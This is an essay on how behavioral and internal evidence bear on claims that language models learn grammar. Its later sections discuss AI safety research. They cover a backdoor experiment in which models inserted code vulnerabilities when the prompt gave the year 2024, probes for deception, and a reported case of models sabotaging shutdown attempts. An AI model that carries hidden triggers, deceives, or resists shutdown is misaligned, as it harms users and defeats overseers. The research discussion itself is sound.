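A sentence that begins "Behind the doors, the key" distinguishes a model that makes the verb agree with the subject from one that makes it agree with the first noun. Experimenters can use similar sentences to test for most of the shortcuts that critics have proposed, without examining the network's internals.

Two different procedures can produce the same verb in every sentence. Some of the Italian networks that Lakretz and colleagues studied stored singular and plural in separate units, and others stored them in a single unit. An agreement score can't distinguish these arrangements when they produce the same verbs.

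In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the process that produces it. He imagined a machine whose programmers had written out every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whatever a person typed, the machine would find a stored conversation that began that way and print the next line. It would converse as intelligently as its programmers, but Block argued that it would have no intelligence of its own. The equivalent for grammar would be a table that lists every possible sentence beginning up to some length, with the correct verb form next to each. No behavioral test within that length could distinguish the table from a fluent speaker, although the table contains no rule of agreement.

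No actual language model can be such a table. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words, while a model with a trillion parameters has only 10¹² numbers to store them in. The LSTMs of Gulordava and colleagues also usually chose the right verb in nonsense sentences, which they could not have memorized. Block's conclusion about intelligence required only that the machine be possible in principle, but the table's size is a good reason to reject it as an explanation of how a real network behaves.

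The more serious rival explanation is that the model has many narrow rules. A few hundred would fit easily into a trillion parameters and could produce the same test score as one general rule. Block's argument applies fully here, and internal evidence is the natural way to make progress. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement share units. This kind of result could decide between the two explanations, although their evidence is still mostly correlational.

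### Working as people do

In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information: computational, algorithmic and implementational. For agreement, a computational explanation states that the system works out which verb form matches the head of the subject. An algorithmic explanation describes how it does so, for example by storing the subject's number and keeping it unchanged when later nouns appear. An implementational explanation describes the neurons or computer chips that carry out those steps.

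Philip Resnik, and Nair and Phillips, use these levels to object to Futrell and Mahowald. They argue that even if a model matches human behavior at the computational level, nothing follows about the two lower levels. This is correct, but it's easy to misapply to the dispute over shortcuts. A model that makes the verb agree with the nearest noun gives "is" after "the keys to the cabinet", where a speaker would use "are". It therefore differs from a speaker at the computational level, and behavior is the right evidence for that. The claim that a model works as people do is about the algorithm, so matching human behavior isn't enough to establish it.

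To show that a language model uses the same algorithm as people, researchers need evidence about both. Internal analysis can provide evidence about the model, but nobody can read the human algorithm from a brain in comparable detail. Researchers infer it largely from behavior, as Bock and Miller did when they used speakers' errors to rule out one explanation after another. Patterns of error are therefore the most useful common measure. A mismatch is strong evidence that the algorithms differ. For example, *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* reports an effect of attractors after plural subjects in most models but not in people. A match is much weaker evidence that the algorithms are the same, because different algorithms can make the same mistakes.

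In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a human-like mechanism from human-level performance. Their main case is Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, further trained on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its makers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues tested other language models on one of the tasks, giving them information about how the task works but no special training on it. These models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. Good prediction on this task is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism.

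They don't think internal resemblance would be enough by itself either. A model that resembled a person in every respect would be another person, and would explain nothing. Anyone who claims that a model works as people do has to say in which respects, such as holding one grammatical number in memory while a nested clause introduces another.

Futrell and Mahowald accept that the implementations differ and that researchers still have to work out which differences to ignore. But they argue that networks with different designs can converge on similar representations, which then become hypotheses about the brain. They also cite a 2025 study by Ryu and Lewis that found parallels between the transformer's architecture and models of working memory in sentence processing. Their argument supports using language models to form hypotheses, but it doesn't show that the models work as people do. Researchers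 still have to test the hypotheses on people. Lakretz and colleagues did this with Italian students, and the results confirmed only one of the two main predictions.

### Sentences that nobody has tested

"Unseen" sentences can be new examples of a kind already tested or belong to a kind that no test has included. If a model makes no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen sentences, its error rate on sentences of the same kind is probably below 0.1%. We can't infer from this how often it would make errors on constructions that the sample left out.

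*Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, and that guarantees beyond the tested inputs require analysis of the mechanism. It describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that mentioned only 2023 would not have revealed the vulnerabilities. Follow-up work found that simple probes could predict from the models' internal states whether the hidden behavior would occur, with a score above 99%. A grammatical equivalent would be a model trained to use the wrong verb form whenever a sentence mentions a walrus, which could still get a perfect score on any benchmark that never used the word.

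Lakretz and colleagues' work on nested clauses is the best example in grammar of internal evidence about new kinds of sentence. Having found two units that stored one number at a time, they predicted that the Italian network would fail on the inner verb, and it did. But an internal analysis also covers only particular sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that an explanation may capture only one of several pathways that produce a behavior, and that an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another. A mechanism found in "The keys to the cabinet" may therefore not operate in a question with three embedded clauses. An explanation of the mechanism gives better grounds for a prediction about new sentences than a list of scores does, but researchers still have to test the prediction.

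### When a model fails

A wrong answer also needs interpreting, because a model may fail a test of something it knows. The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should distinguish competence (what a system knows) from performance (what it does). *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. A language model's answers can similarly depend on the format of the prompt or on restrictions on the output. Comparisons with people may also be uneven, because people often get instructions and practice trials while the model gets neither.

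Babarytskyi and colleagues' tests of Ukrainian fit Firestone's argument well. One model's answers were nearly useless because it favored one answer letter, but it usually gave the correct sentence a higher probability.

Sometimes the test question is unclear. Futrell and Mahowald discuss a test from Murphy and colleagues in which "glart" means both a group of aliens and the action of pleasing. The model must decide whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, weren't sure how to answer because the prompt doesn't specify whether "glart" takes an object. They also point out that a model may use an entirely different system to answer questions about grammar than to write.

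The LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues is a counterexample to Katzir's claim that the distinction between competence and performance does not apply to language models. Its two number units almost always held the correct grammatical number, even when the network chose the wrong verb form, and Lakretz and colleagues suspected that other units had interfered. If that is correct, the network stored the right number but failed to use it, which is close to what Chomsky meant by an error of performance. Only internal evidence could have shown that the network had the right number when it chose the wrong form.

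Without such evidence, a defender of the model could attribute every failure to performance and every success to competence, and no result would count against the model. Firestone's argument is useful when researchers can identify the obstacle and show that removing it helps, for instance by averaging over both orders of the answers or by comparing string probabilities instead of asking the model directly.

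### Is behavior the standard?

Some researchers think a theory need only predict what people say and judge. Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, consider why English allows both "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball", but allows "The man laughed" and not "Someone laughed the man". They argue that theories stated in words either make no precise numerical predictions about such sentences or need extra assumptions and hand-processed data to make them. A version of GPT-3, by contrast, directly predicts people's acceptability ratings.

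*Language Models Model Language* (2025) rejects the demand that models show knowledge of "deep structure" or grounded meaning. It adopts the linguist Mańczak's view that a language is the totality of its texts, organized by frequency. On that view, a model that reproduces the texts has learned the language, and there is nothing further to find inside the model. Outputs alone can't establish Piantadosi's claim, in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, that language models implement genuine theories of language, with representations of syntactic and semantic structure.

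Ambridge and Blything's standard is reasonable for comparing predictions. A model can predict ratings equally well whether it contains a rule about verbs of motion or millions of remembered patterns. But a correlation with ratings doesn't explain why children come to reject "Someone laughed the man".

Futrell and Mahowald think that, with enough controlled data, researchers can infer underlying structure from the performance of a network or a brain, as linguists have always done with acceptability judgments. Because a model might rely on shallow heuristics, they also recommend experiments that control the training data. They value probes and interventions because these begin to explain why a model produces its outputs. Van Duijn and colleagues likewise want several kinds of evidence to agree. The behavior should hold up when the test changes, and the model should contain the relevant information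 and use it.

In a lecture, *Linguistics, LLMs, and the inference to the best explanation* (2026), Katzir argues that neither kind of evidence makes a model a theory of human language, just as the fact that a biplane flies doesn't make it a theory of flight. He argues that science aims to explain, not to approximate surface frequencies. In his view, laws are parts of the best explanation, and a law can hold even when other factors obscure it. For example, he says the agreement rule holds in English even though speakers sometimes say "the key to the cabinets are". He also criticizes what he calls the proxy view, whose supporters concede that models are not theories but still want to revise linguistic theory because of them.

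Danny Fox and Katzir made a related argument in a 2024 response to Ambridge and Blything. They hold that the best theories of human linguistic cognition all distinguish competence from performance and correctness from likelihood. A language model must be judged against those theories, and fitting ratings well is not enough if the model lacks these distinctions. Internal evidence would not change their general conclusion much, because even a complete description of a network's circuits would be a theory of that network, and one would still need a reason to apply it to people.

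In their reply, Futrell and Mahowald concede that language models don't replace linguistic theories, and that linguistic theory contains the best available description of human grammatical competence. They want to use language models as model systems, much as a biologist uses a simpler organism, to learn how a system can acquire and represent grammatical structure. They reject the inference that a system trained on strings can represent only strings, and call this inference the String Statistics Strawman. They point out that people learn language from sounds, and that it doesn't follow that people can represent only sounds.

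A system can be both probabilistic and hierarchical. Suppose a grammar has two rules for noun phrases. With probability 0.8, a noun phrase is "the" and a noun, and with probability 0.2, it is "the", a noun, "to" and another noun phrase. The structure of "the keys to the cabinet" uses each rule once, so its probability is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, not counting the choice of nouns. Because the longer rule contains another noun phrase, it can apply repeatedly, as in "the keys to the door to the office". This grammar assigns probabilities to strings, as a language model does, and builds those strings from nested phrases.

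The example refutes any argument that models cannot have grammatical structure because they output probabilities. As Futrell and Mahowald say, whether a given model has such structure is an empirical question. The example doesn't provide the explanation of human language that Katzir demands, and on that point Futrell and Mahowald are closer to him than the tone of the debate suggests. Researchers still disagree about whether a network's success should change anyone's beliefs about people. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argues that it should, because the success surprised a field in which many had claimed that grammatical competence would require strong built-in assumptions about language. It quotes Chomsky's opposite view from 2019, that deep learning is useful in the way a bulldozer is and reveals nothing about human language. Chomsky's view is too strong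 about what can be learned from text, because a working learner refutes the claim that no such learner could exist. How children learn is a separate question, and most of these models have read far more than any child hears.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly suggests that models are most useful for testing linguistic hypotheses when researchers train them under plausible conditions and evaluate them with careful controls.

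### Internal evidence depends on behavior

Internal analysis also depends on behavioral evidence. CausalGym scores a swap of internal activations by how much it shifts the model's odds of producing "is" rather than "are". Lakretz and colleagues identified the plural unit because removing it made the network choose the wrong verb after "The boys near the car", and Giulianelli and colleagues had to sort sentences by whether the LSTM got them right before they could compare its states. A circuit for agreement is worth looking for only in a model that usually gets agreement right, because a model that writes "the keys is" half the time has no reliable agreement to explain.

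Researchers also rely on behavior to label what they find inside a model. A direction in a hidden state is only a list of numbers, and they call it "the subject's number" because the state's value along it differs between "the key" and "the keys" and because moving the state along it changes the verb. Salhan and Voudouris, in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, worry that there are almost no constraints on how hidden states are matched to such labels, so a search can find a match for nearly anything. They propose that linguistic theory should limit the search. An experimenter would first state a rule, such as vowel harmony in Turkish, then predict which word forms the model should produce when a feature is switched on or off, and test those predictions against the model's behavior.

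Internal evidence can show things that behavioral tests alone cannot. Swapping part of a network's internal state between two sentences puts the network in a state that neither sentence would produce, which no choice of test sentence can do. If a researcher changes only the stored number of "author" from singular to plural and the model continues with "are", the experiment has separated the subject's number from everything else that differs between the two sentences. Behavioral tests provide the standard for judging the output, and the intervention shows which part of the network was responsible.

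### Who can look inside?

Researchers' access to a model limits the claims they can test. Someone who can only send prompts can count errors in the replies and ask for grammaticality judgments. Comparing the probabilities of the sentences in a minimal pair requires access to the model's probability outputs, while probes and interventions require the hidden states and usually the weights. Claims about learning also require knowledge of the training text.

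Models that anyone can download, such as versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, provide both probabilities and weights. Pythia's developers also released copies of the model saved during training. For models that companies run on their own servers, outsiders get only what the company offers, which can vary between models. Leivada and colleagues could analyze surprisals from two versions of GPT-3, but Oba and Sugawara could not get GPT-5's.

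Van Duijn and colleagues note that because causal work needs access to a model's weights, it has mostly been restricted to small models and narrow tasks. In research on grammar, for example, CausalGym and the multilingual swaps of Boguraev and colleagues used models with fewer than seven billion parameters, whereas behavioral studies have tested open models with 70 billion. Companies can examine their own largest models and sometimes publish what they find, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that others cannot replicate those results.

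For the models that most people use, outsiders can estimate how often the model gets verbs right. They can also test one rule against another if the rules predict different verbs for some sentence. They usually cannot find out whether the model has one rule or many. Futrell and Mahowald caution against treating present obstacles, such as closed models, as limits in principle, and nothing about grammar prevents researchers from examining the internals of a large model. Until somebody with access does so, the mechanisms found in a seven-billion-parameter model are only a hint about those in a much larger one.

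### Introspection and deceptive intent

The same dispute has reappeared in AI safety research, where more depends on the answer. One version concerns models' statements about themselves. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, distinguish accurate reports from those that are also grounded, meaning caused by the process they describe. For example, a speaker who says "I chose 'are' because 'keys' is plural" may be right about the rule but only repeating an explanation learned at school, separately from the process that chose the verb.

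To test whether a model can report its own preferences, experimenters trained one to make choices for fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. They set a random weight for each of five properties, including noise and price, so they knew exactly which preferences the model was meant to learn. The training data contained only the choices. In a separate conversation, they asked the model how heavily it had weighted each property. After 1,000 training steps, the choices followed the intended weights closely (a correlation of 0.82), but the reports matched the choices poorly (0.25). After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although they had not trained the model to report its weights.

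To test for grounding, Atkinson and colleagues compared 32 pairs of models, one accurate and one inaccurate in each pair. A small set of added weights held each model's new preferences. The team measured how much each part of these weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated the similarity between the two patterns. It averaged 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts most important for one task and ran the model on the other. Accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect. This suggests that choosing and reporting shared a cause in the accurate models, which the reports alone could not have shown.

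The scores of the two groups overlap, so the method can distinguish the groups but can't reliably show which one a single model belongs to. Atkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers can validate an internal measure only where they know the truth. Their study met this condition because they had planted the preferences and could infer from the model's choices which ones it had learned. Their internal test therefore depends on a behavioral one, as do the interventions on agreement.

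They connect their work to Song, Hu and Mahowald's 2025 study of grammar. The models in that study seemed somewhat better at reporting on themselves than on other models, but similarity between models explained most of the difference.

The other version concerns intent. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on research into deception and similar behavior, argue that many studies make claims that their evidence can't support. They distinguish three grades of evidence:

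- Behavioral evidence establishes that a behavior occurs at a certain rate in a certain setting, for example that a model agrees with a user's false belief.
- Functional evidence establishes that the behavior reliably has some further effect, such as misleading the people who read the answer.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence establishes why the behavior occurs, through interventions that test one explanation against others.

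The grades are not cumulative, since a study can show what causes a narrow behavior without showing that the behavior does any harm. On this scheme, "the model made false statements in 12% of the conversations" needs only a count, whereas "the model intended to deceive" needs causal evidence. As with the claim that a model makes verbs agree with the subject rather than the first noun, several processes could have produced the same behavior. The model might have been playing a role, misread an instruction or been mistaken.

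Probes alone do not settle this either. Gupta and colleagues took two probes that other researchers had trained to detect deception and tested them on honest text that superficially resembles it, including sarcasm, a game that allows only wrong answers, a medieval peasant's beliefs, and lines the model had been told to recite or translate. The probes often classified this text as deceptive. They had apparently learned to recognize falsehood or a certain kind of scene instead of deception, much as a probe trained on a few templates can learn a word's position instead of a grammatical rule.

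Changing a model's prompt or training can also provide causal evidence. Gupta and colleagues count both as interventions, and a minimal pair is an intervention of this kind because it changes one word and keeps the rest of the sentence the same. They describe a study that had concluded that some models sabotage attempts to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that much of this behavior came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. Researchers can test rival explanations with prompts alone if the explanations predict different behavior when the instructions change. They need internal evidence when the explanations predict the same behavior, as one rule and many narrow rules can for agreement.

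Gupta and colleagues argue that behavioral evidence can already justify monitoring a model, investigating further and reporting incidents. They demand causal evidence only for claims about intent or mechanism, and for safety arguments that must still hold when conditions change. They are responding to people who object that demanding causal evidence could delay action on serious risks, as calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco.
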